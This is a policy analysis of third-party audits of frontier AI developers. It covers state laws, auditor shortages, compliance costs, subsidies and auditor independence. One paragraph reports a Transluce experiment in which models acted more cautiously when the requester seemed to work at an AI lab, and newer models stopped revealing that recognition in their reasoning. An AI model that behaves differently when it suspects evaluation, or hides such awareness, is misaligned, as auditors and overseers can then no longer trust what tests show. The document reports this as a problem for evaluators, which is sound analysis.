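Large accounting firms have long practice in writing reports that outsiders rely on. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work in a similar way. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that auditors have a reputation to lose. The threat of collapse may deter auditors less in a tiny market, because if only four firms could audit frontier developers, a regulator would hesitate to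 close one. Accounting firms would also have to bring in technical staff to pass Illinois's competence test.

Government institutes, of which the UK AI Security Institute is the best known, can test models without depending on developers for income, but they don't sell yearly audits. The European Union appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). They sit on a scientific panel that can alert regulators to risky models, which is a different job from checking a company's security controls and logs.

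None of these organisations appears to hold formal accreditation for auditing frontier AI. Virginia is studying whether to license such auditors, and Transparency Coalition expects a bill there in early 2027. Illinois has no scheme for approving auditors, so at first each developer will have to judge whether its auditor is competent.

### What California will ask of assessors

California has gone furthest towards accreditation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The law creates a category of independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks.

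The final text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, says that by 1 January 2028 the agency must have an application process, criteria for recognising an IVO and a procedure for suspending one. The agency need not have recognised any IVOs by then, although Stan wrote shortly before the signing that it must certify them by that date.

The law puts several demands on the organisations themselves:

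- An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests, measures and methods it plans to use.
- The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the firms it assesses.
- An IVO may charge the assessed firm a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.
- Once recognised, an IVO must report each year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.
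- The agency must consider misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity when it decides whether to suspend an IVO.

The cybersecurity condition matters for weight theft, because an assessor's files may describe exactly how a developer protects its weights.

Developers don't have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The main incentive is that a court hearing a claim for harm caused by AI must treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early draft that offered a much stronger incentive, civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified. That would have created strong demand for assessors, but also rewarded developers for finding the most lenient one.

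*SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance's opposition letter, objects that the bill sets no minimum experience for an IVO and doesn't require accreditation or independently validated methods. The group's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in avoiding audits, but the criticism is fair because the bill tells the agency what to consider and lets it decide how much is enough. The group would rather build on international standards. It counts more than 20 AI-related standards from the main international committee, but doesn't identify one for auditing the security of model weights.

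Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with California law. Registration identifies the auditors and requires them to follow independence rules, but it does not prove that they are skilled.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a firm that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version instead bars them from discussing jobs with a client during the audit, and adds a general ban on interests that would impair independence. The weaker rule keeps more people available, because some of the best-qualified auditors will have recently left a developer.

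California's criteria are due on the same day that Illinois's audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors will probably start work before California has recognised any IVOs.

### The audit clause that California dropped

California legislators had already faced the shortage of auditors in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set the 2030 start date for SB 53's audits to give the market four years to grow. People commenting on a state expert report in March had complained that the field was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. The committee accepted this but argued that government should help create a useful market when economic forces don't. An audit requirement with a fixed start date gives assessors a reason to hire and train people in advance.

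The clause had been removed by September. The committee's later analysis lists its removal among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the talks. The office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, would not say who had edited the text, so it is unclear whether the clause was removed because of the shortage of auditors, the cost or something else.

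New York's final RAISE Act also omits the audit requirement that was in the version both houses had passed by July 2025. Illinois then chose 2028 for its audits, two years earlier than California had thought realistic.

### Signs of strain

Testers were short of time and computing power by July 2026. Some told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that developers now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Testers often shared one connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit. Larger tests also needed more computing power, which made some too expensive to build.

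Good test material can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Information on twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the models.

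Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes much of the strain to developers giving access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Illinois's audit should ease that problem because the law guarantees the auditor access. The evidence from Axios is anecdotal, though, and comes from people who would benefit from more time and money. It also predates the access Anthropic gave METR in October.

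Assessors also lack adequate methods, and more money won't quickly solve that. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the person appeared to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

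This problem affects audits of weight security much less. A guard may be more alert on inspection day, but a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether or not an auditor is present. Security firms already have methods for testing such controls, so the supply of weight-security auditors could grow sooner than the supply of people who can judge a model's behaviour.

### How many assessors six developers need

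The number of assessors depends on how much work each developer buys:

staff needed = developers × audits per year × person-months per audit ÷ months each assessor spends on audits

An assessor who works 220 days a year averages about 18 a month, so the 480-day AAL-2 audit priced earlier takes 26 person-months. The table assumes that each assessor spends eight months a year on audits and the rest on training, building tests and finding clients.

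| Work for each developer | Person-months a year | Staff for 6 developers | Staff for 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-security audit with a short penetration test | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| One AAL-2 audit | 26 | 20 | 33 |
| One AAL-2 audit, plus an AAL-1 audit of each of four new models | 52 | 39 | 65 |
| Six assessors on site all year | 72 | 54 | 90 |

No public count of qualified people seems to exist. Many will be unavailable because assessors share the same few experts. METR staff took part in all three of the best-documented recent assessments, and the six at Anthropic can't also work at Google. If there are 100 qualified people, which is a guess, and half have other commitments, 50 are available.

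Security vetting could shrink the pool further. Illinois doesn't require government clearance, but a site built to the SL5 standard would have to escort anyone without the highest level of vetting. Clearances take a long time to get and, as Thiergart noted, many key engineers aren't American citizens. If two in five of the remaining assessors couldn't get clearance in time, 30 would be left. They could do a yearly AAL-2 audit of all six developers, but not the extra audits of new models.

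Timing can cause a shortage of assessors even when the yearly total looks sufficient. Six AAL-2 audits that start together need six teams of six, or 36 people. The White House deadline concentrates hiring in this way, but Illinois developers could spread their audits over the year because the state's law sets no completion date.

Conflicts of interest usually rule out an assessor for only one developer. Someone who left OpenAI last year may be a poor choice to audit OpenAI but a good one to audit Google. If nine of the 30 assessors had a conflict with any given developer, each developer could still choose from 21, and careful scheduling would keep most of the assessors employed.

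A conflict of interest rules out more assessors when it affects a whole organisation rather than one person. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate OpenAI's agents, and Accenture is investing alongside Anthropic in evaluation. If Illinois treated either arrangement as a financial interest, no employee of that assessor could audit that developer.

Long placements create a subtler conflict of interest. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors beside a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Replacing the team every year or two would reduce the risk, but each developer would then need a second qualified team to take over.

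### What happened when defence contractors needed assessors

The US Department of Defense has faced a much larger shortage of assessors in CMMC, its certification scheme for contractors. The department relies on a non-profit, the Cyber AB, to authorise private assessment firms. There were 92 of these firms in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *More CMMC concerns highlighted in the new GAO report*, and 103 by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

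Estimates of how many contractors need a Level 2 certificate vary. ExecutiveGov gives about 80,000, well below the department's own forecast of 118,000. Even on the lower figure, the workload is heavy:

80,000 contractors ÷ 3 years ÷ 103 firms ≈ 259 assessments per firm per year

That is about five assessments a week for each firm. If each assessment takes 25 working days, as the department assumes, every firm would need 29 full-time assessors, and the industry would need about 3,000. Payam Pourkhomami, chief executive of the technology company OSIbeyond, told ExecutiveGov that roughly 1 per cent of the contractors that need Level 2 had achieved it. Contractors were already booking assessments months ahead, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*.

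The department also had trouble checking the assessors. Its inspector general recommended that the Cyber AB verify within 30 days that the head of quality control at every assessment firm held the required certificate (DoD OIG, 2025). Firms that could not prove this were to lose their authorisation until they did. Firms should have had to prove such a basic qualification before they began work.

Officials told the GAO that they had not documented a plan in case private assessors could not meet demand. The department can issue waivers, but the GAO warned that these would not address the cause of the shortage and could undermine the programme if the department issued too many.

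In July 2026 the department suspended the next phase, which would have required many contractors to get outside assessments from 10 November. Alspach's *CMMC* (2026) reports that the stated focus of the subsequent review was cost and complexity for smaller contractors, not the supply of assessors. By late October a task force had proposed short- and medium-term fixes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

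The suspension probably hurt assessment firms that had hired people for November. They may wait longer to hire for the next deadline, which would make the shortage worse then. Frontier AI has one advantage, since a regulator with a few dozen assessors to vet could check each one's record.

### Ways to widen the pool, and what they cost

#### Tiered accreditation

A regulator could approve assessors for the work they can do now, such as an SL3 security review or an AAL-1 audit, and let them qualify for harder work later. CMMC divides work this way, with self-assessment at the lowest level and government assessors at the highest. The main expense is writing and updating the criteria. Ten specialists working on them for a year would cost about $4.6 million at AVERI's budget per employee. Tiered approval could also mislead customers, who may not know how little an AAL-1 audit checks.

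#### An overseer of auditors

A supervisory body could inspect the auditors' work, as happens with auditors of listed companies. California's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of AB 1405 is a rough guide to the cost, although it was for a register, which does less than an inspectorate. If six developers split that cost equally, each would pay $0.8 million to $1.7 million a year. The auditors' time in an AAL-2 audit costs about $1.2 million, so supervision could cost as much as the audit work itself unless other AI auditors shared the cost.

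#### Consortia

Few organisations have every skill an audit needs, but several could bid together. OpenAI did something similar when it divided the Hugging Face work among CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research. Coordination would cost about $120,000 per AAL-2 audit if it added a tenth to the auditors' days. One member would have to take responsibility for the whole report, because otherwise each might assume that another had checked the places where their work meets.

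#### Recruits from universities

SB 813 allows academic institutions to act as AI auditors, and Chiodo and Steinhardt both hold university posts. Training 20 recruits for a year would cost about $9.3 million at AVERI's budget per employee, and less at academic salaries. But developers want the same skills and could hire the recruits away as soon as they finish training.

#### Legal protection

Assessors could do bolder work if developers could not silence them by contract. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have protected outside firms working on catastrophic risk when they reported serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Legislators later removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Restoring that coverage would take little public money. The draft also exposed auditors to civil penalties for their own violations, which would encourage careful work but make insurance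 more expensive, especially for small non-profits.

### Whether a deadline would produce shallow audits

Critics of early mandates expect weak assessors to rush into the market. The Business Software Alliance argues that official recognition now could favour particular methods before anyone knows which work. The CMMC inspector general's findings support the worry about quality. An AAL-1 audit is also financially tempting, because it takes a quarter of the working days of an AAL-2 audit and a reader of the published summary might not notice the difference. A shallow audit could do more harm than none if it persuaded customers and legislators that poorly guarded weights were safe.

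Supporters reply that people won't train as assessors until the job exists. This was the Assembly committee's reason for setting a date, and the history of financial audits supports it. Auditors' fees rose well above forecasts when the Sarbanes-Oxley rules took effect, but companies' average costs fell by more than half within a few years. The number of authorised CMMC firms grew by 12 per cent in about five months as the November deadline approached, but this was far too slow for the number of contractors waiting.

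Demand for audits will attract people to the work, but it does less to ensure quality, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has little reason to pick the strictest one. Illinois could probably find enough auditors for six developers by 2028, but it is less likely to have an agreed test of their competence.

Starting with weight security would reduce the risk. Six developers would need only about eight assessors for it, and security firms already know most of the methods. Illinois requires the auditor to cover the whole framework from the first year, but an auditor could still examine weight security in depth and state where the rest of the audit was less thorough.

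## Who pays: firms, governments and users

Illinois requires each large developer to hire and pay its own auditor, but the developer may pass part of the cost to its customers by raising prices or to its shareholders by accepting a lower profit. Taxpayers also bear a share when a profitable American company deducts the expense. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting $200 million of compliance spending lowers the company's tax bill by $42 million.

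### How a cost reaches prices

Pass-through is the share of a firm's added cost that reaches its customers as higher prices. It depends partly on whether the cost grows with sales.

Protected chips make every unit of computing more expensive. Tuned software running on eight protected chips lost about 3 per cent of its throughput, so each token needs about 3.1 per cent more hardware. If a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to compute, protection adds about 12 cents to that cost. Some sales that were barely profitable would then lose money, which gives the firm a direct reason to charge more.

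A yearly audit costs roughly the same however many tokens a firm sells. It normally doesn't change the most profitable price, because raising the price would drive away as many customers as it would have without the audit. The firm therefore pays for the audit mostly out of profit at first. Prices can rise later if the cost pushes weaker firms out of the market or keeps new ones from entering.

Exempt rivals also limit price rises. In a textbook model named after the economist Antoine Cournot, n firms sell identical products and each chooses how much to supply. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and a rule adds a cost per unit for k of the firms:

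price rise = added cost per unit × k ÷ (n + 1)

The table applies this to five firms and the 12-cent cost.

| Firms the rule covers | Price rise per million tokens | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10 cents | 83% |
| 3 of 5 | 6 cents | 50% |
| 1 of 5 | 2 cents | 17% |

When the rule covers only some firms, they absorb more of the cost and also lose sales to the exempt ones. A customer who needs the strongest model may have no exempt rival to turn to, but many customers do have a choice. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that model costs pushed the gross margin of Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent by June. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Harvey switched because of high prices, not a security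 surcharge, but a large surcharge would give other customers the same reason to leave.

New York's law applies to frontier models that operate in the state, wherever the developer is based. But the state could struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign rival with no American office, so that company may be exempt in practice.

### Whether fixed costs entrench large firms

Suppose compliance cost $200 million a year whatever the firm's size. That would be 0.4 per cent of revenue for a firm as big as OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, as Fortune reported in December. The last column shows how much the price of a $20 monthly subscription would have to rise to recover the cost if no customers left.

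| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Rise in a $20 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.4% | $0.08 |
| $10 billion | 2% | $0.40 |
| $5 billion | 4% | $0.80 |
| $2 billion | 10% | $2.00 |
| $500 million | 40% | $8.00 |

The smallest firm could not charge $28 for something its rivals sell for about $20, so it would have to find most of the money elsewhere or leave the market.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes federal legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders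 are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his explanation that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

#### Where the threshold lies

The usual reply is that thresholds, such as the $500 million revenue test in the state laws, exempt small firms. New York's definition of a frontier developer also appears to count only the computing a company itself uses. A startup that adapts someone else's model would stay outside the law unless its own training passed 10²⁶ operations, so most of the small custom models Sacks worries about would be exempt.

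That reply is weaker for a lower threshold. In October, Sacks criticised Anthropic's draft bill, which would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would in time cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the threshold at about a hundredth of the computing behind leading models.

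If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run that reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million. Many startups can raise that much. A burden of $200 million a year would be 14 times the cost of the training run. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller firms unless the law also has a revenue test.

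Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise its draft AI safety bill. Safety advocates had objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, so the revision may not address Sacks's objection.

#### How much of the cost is fixed

The $200 million in the example is far more than the Illinois audit should cost. Even the high estimate of $4.5 million is 0.9 per cent of revenue for a developer at the threshold. A cost of $200 million is plausible only if a rule requires much stronger security, and much of that cost would depend on the developer's size. A smaller developer has fewer staff to supervise, fewer chips to protect and less floor space to shield. It could also rent space in a protected data centre from a cloud company, which would turn part of the building cost into a price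 per chip-hour.

Some costs are fixed, including round-the-clock monitoring, secure network design and much of the audit. Because the duties start at a revenue threshold, a developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on all these costs at once, with only $2 million in extra sales. It can't avoid them by splitting itself up, because the laws count affiliates' revenue, but it could stay under the threshold by delaying a product or turning down a contract. Legislators could phase the duties in, for example by requiring only an AAL-1 audit below $2 billion in revenue, but weights that may be just as dangerous would then get a shallower check.

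#### Who gains from Amodei's plan

Amodei's motives have also drawn criticism from people who favour regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that preserved the present order would benefit Anthropic as the leader. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation brings accusations of regulatory capture.

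Parts of the plan seem poorly suited to keeping competitors out, because they would slow the leading developers more than their rivals. The plan would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, which would give slower rivals time to catch up. Anthropic has already delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen.

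The argument that regulation entrenches large AI firms is weak against the state laws, because they exempt small firms and cost large ones little. It would be much stronger against a federal rule that required SL4 or SL5 security for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

### Developers who publish their weights

A developer that lets anyone download its weights has to guard each model only until its release. But most developers are training another model by then, so they would still need a protected training site all year. They would save money on the data centres that serve the released model, which could use ordinary chips, buildings and staff.

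This gives open developers a cost advantage that grows with the security standard. If a rule added 14 per cent to the cost of a closed developer's data centres, as the estimates for shielding and protected chips suggest, customers would have another reason to switch to a model they can download. The rule would make closed models harder to steal, but it would also move some business to models whose weights are already public. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about downloadable models because users can customise them until few safeguards remain.

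A developer might publish a model's weights to avoid the cost of protecting them. This seems unlikely at the leading companies, which earn their money by selling access, but more plausible at a company whose model is a year behind and brings in little revenue. A developer that passes the thresholds would still need the Illinois audit after publishing.

### The case for public money

A developer that loses its weights suffers only part of the damage. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a flaw in a model for use in a future war. The flaw would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it. IAPS points out that a breach can harm a firm's competitors as well as national security. For instance, a thief who sells cheap access to a stolen model takes customers from every developer.

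Economists call such harms to outsiders externalities. A firm that considers only its own losses will buy a security measure if:

cost of the measure < reduction in the chance of theft × the firm's own loss

Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 5 percentage points. A theft would cost the firm $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The firm would refuse to pay for the measure because it is worth only $50 million a year to the firm, even though it is worth $500 million a year to society as a whole.

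Competition makes this worse. A developer that spends $200 million on security while its rivals spend nothing has less money for chips and researchers, and may release its models later. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom. Every developer might prefer that all of them had strong security, but none wants to be the first to pay for it.

Amodei describes hiring as a force in the other direction. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may work for a published safety policy, but it should work less well for weight security, because job candidates can't see most of the controls. The account also comes from Anthropic's CEO, and the company benefits from a reputation for responsible practices.

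Underinvestment gives governments a reason to act, but not necessarily to pay for security themselves. A binding standard would stop firms from cutting security spending to compete, because every covered firm would have to spend at once. The companies that create the risk and the customers who benefit would bear the cost. Frontier developers with tens of billions of dollars in revenue are not obvious candidates for public support.

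Public money makes more sense for things a firm can't sensibly buy alone. A developer has little reason to pay for a design its rivals can copy, and it can't buy an intelligence agency's knowledge of how foreign spies work. Subsidies could also stop a strict standard from driving customers to competitors exempt from it, though the government would then be paying to keep closed models cheap.

### Four ways to spend it

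#### Government-owned facilities

Nevo proposes that the federal government own the SL5 data centres and run them with private partners, much as the Department of Energy runs its national laboratories. Taxpayers would pay the tens of billions of dollars and bear the risk that the sites become obsolete.

The subsidy to developers could be much smaller than the construction budget. If the sites cost $30 billion, 14 per cent more than ordinary ones, about $3.7 billion of that pays for security. The other $26.3 billion buys computing capacity, which developers could rent at market prices. If the government let them use it for free, taxpayers would also be paying for ordinary business costs.

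Public ownership doesn't guarantee good security either. IAPS warns that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

#### Research funding

Research grants would pay for tools that every developer could use. Nevo wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund ways of mathematically checking software and replacing its insecure parts. Nevo also wants agencies to share some of their anti-tampering technology with chipmakers. IAPS suggests starting with two new DARPA programme managers, one for AI hardware and one for physical supply chains.

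A tested design reduces fixed costs for both small and large developers, because they don't have to invent their own. Developing one takes years, though, and it provides no security until someone pays to build it.

Nevo's proposal also includes quarterly test attacks on important AI systems by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA, using methods that commercial testers can't copy. A private imitation of an SL4 attack would cost about $55 million, so government testing could be worth more to a developer than a research grant.

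#### A tax credit

The *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposed by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a 25 per cent tax credit for qualifying work on AI security and responsible development. A company would have to publish its findings, with redactions where necessary, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years.

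The credit is poorly targeted at preventing weight theft. Protection against unauthorised access falls under one of eight qualifying areas, which also include bias and collaboration between humans and AI, so a company could claim the credit without making its weights more secure. The credit is mainly for research, so shielded walls and guards probably wouldn't qualify. It would also do little for a developer that makes a loss and owes no income tax, unless Congress made the credit refundable or let the firm use it in later years.

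#### Procurement rules

A government can refuse to buy from developers whose security is too weak. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. IAPS thinks a security standard for AI data centres would give governments specific requirements to put in their contracts.

The developer pays first and tries to recover the money in the contract price. A developer that doesn't want government customers can ignore the rule, but one that does may have to improve security everywhere it keeps the weights, because a thief needs only one copy. The contract has to require this explicitly. Otherwise, the developer could keep the government's copy in a shielded building and serve the same model to everyone else from an ordinary one.

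| Instrument | Who pays first | Who is likely to bear the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned facilities | Government | Taxpayers, less any rent from developers | Large commitment before demand is clear |
| Research funding | Government | Taxpayers | Slow, and doesn't pay for construction |
| Tax credit | Developer | Taxpayers for up to a quarter, then owners and customers | May reward unrelated or already planned work |
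| Procurement rules | Developer | Government as a customer, and partly owners and other customers | Misses firms that don't sell to government |

### Paying for what firms would do anyway

Developers already spend heavily to protect their trade secrets, so a subsidy may reward them without changing anything. Its value for money depends on the extra security it produces:

public cost per extra dollar = subsidy ÷ (spending with the subsidy − spending without it)

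The tax credit proposal is meant to address this by requiring a firm to spend more than it did the year before. It doesn't specify whether the credit then applies to the full amount or only to the increase, which makes a large difference. Suppose a firm spent $100 million last year and would have spent $110 million this year without the credit, but spends $120 million with it. The credit would apply to either the full $120 million or the $20 million increase.

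| Reading of the proposal | Credit | Extra security | Public cost per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the increase | $5 million | $10 million | $0.50 |
| 25% of all spending | $30 million | $10 million | $3.00 |

Even the cheaper version pays for $10 million of growth that would have happened anyway. It also gives the firm nothing if it spends $120 million again next year, because $120 million would then be its baseline. A firm could respond by bunching several years of work into one, which is a bad way to run a security team.

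The same objection applies to a public data centre if its tenants would otherwise have built their own, and to research that companies had already planned. It applies less to sharing classified knowledge or testing with an intelligence agency's methods, because no company could do either without the government. Those two would probably be the best places to start.

### Who funds the regulator

Legislators can fund oversight from the state budget or charge the developers. New York's law charges developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's bill included this charge. California taxpayers therefore cover the cost of administering their state's law by default.

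The final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Legislature, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. Developers' shares must cover all of that cost, both direct and indirect. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* reports that a developer that fails to file, or files false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. A ban on operating in New York would hurt a company with $500 million in revenue far more than the daily penalty, which is trivial at that size.

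The charging clause calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what they should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and supervises five developers with $50 billion in revenue each and one with $500 million. Equal shares would cost each developer $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the small one's revenue. If shares were proportional to revenue, the small developer would pay about $12,000 and each large one about $1.2 million. Basing the fee on revenue would avoid adding to the fixed costs that Sacks complains about.

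Charges give a regulator some protection from budget cuts, but New York's office will have very few payers. If one of six equal payers left the state, the other five would each have to pay 20 per cent more. A developer that pays $1 million a year may also feel entitled to complain about how the office spends it. The state could reduce both problems by keeping a reserve and setting the budget several years ahead.

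### When the audited firm pays its auditor

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and may be so without realising it. An AAL-2 audit brings in about $1.7 million in fees and expenses, so five yearly audits are worth about $8.5 million. If a harsh report leads the developer to hire someone else, the auditor loses the rest of that income, and other developers may also be put off hiring it. Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for such contracts can reduce an audit to a rubber stamp, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

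Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, which rules out the most direct kind of pressure on auditors. But the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch to a different one the following year.

Assessors also face pressure because they depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models. This is true even of METR, which charged OpenAI no fee. The legal right of access in Illinois helps only the auditor that the developer has already picked.

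#### Pooled funds

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, so that no auditor would depend on a single client. Six AAL-2 audits at $1.7 million each would cost $10.2 million a year. If the six developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of about one cent per $100 of revenue would cover it. The developers would still bear the cost, so prices and profits would barely change.

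Whoever runs the fund needs to be independent too. If the six developers controlled it together, they could all prefer a lenient auditor. A regulator that bills them anyway, as New York's office will, could collect the money with little extra work.

#### Assigned auditors

A regulator could also choose the auditor, either at random from an approved list or by matching skills to the job. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally picked and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.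 These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of assignment. An auditor's judgement of a developer's internal controls is also harder to recheck than a pollution reading. There are perhaps a few dozen qualified assessors, so a random draw could select someone who recently worked for a competitor. Developers would need a limited right to object, so that they didn't have to share their most valuable secrets with people they had good reason to distrust.

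#### Insurers

An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants an accurate audit, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors for this reason, though two of their co-authors work for a company that insures AI risks. The developer would pay for the audit through its premium, and good security would lower that premium.

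This depends on insurers being willing to cover AI risks. Some have asked for permission to exclude them, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and require explicit cover in public contracts. Weight theft would be hard to price, since insurers have only a few known leaks to learn from. Insurers also care only about losses they might have to pay. In the earlier example, an insurer covering only the developer's own $1 billion loss would have no reason to worry about the $9 billion that falls on everyone else, so its auditor could accept security that is too weak for the public.

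Business customers in sensitive industries could also pay for audits, and a scheme could combine several of these funding sources. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Illinois could gather evidence by assigning auditors to half of its developers and letting the rest choose their own. Six developers are too few for a statistical test, but a second team could recheck part of each audit and compare what the assigned and chosen auditors missed.
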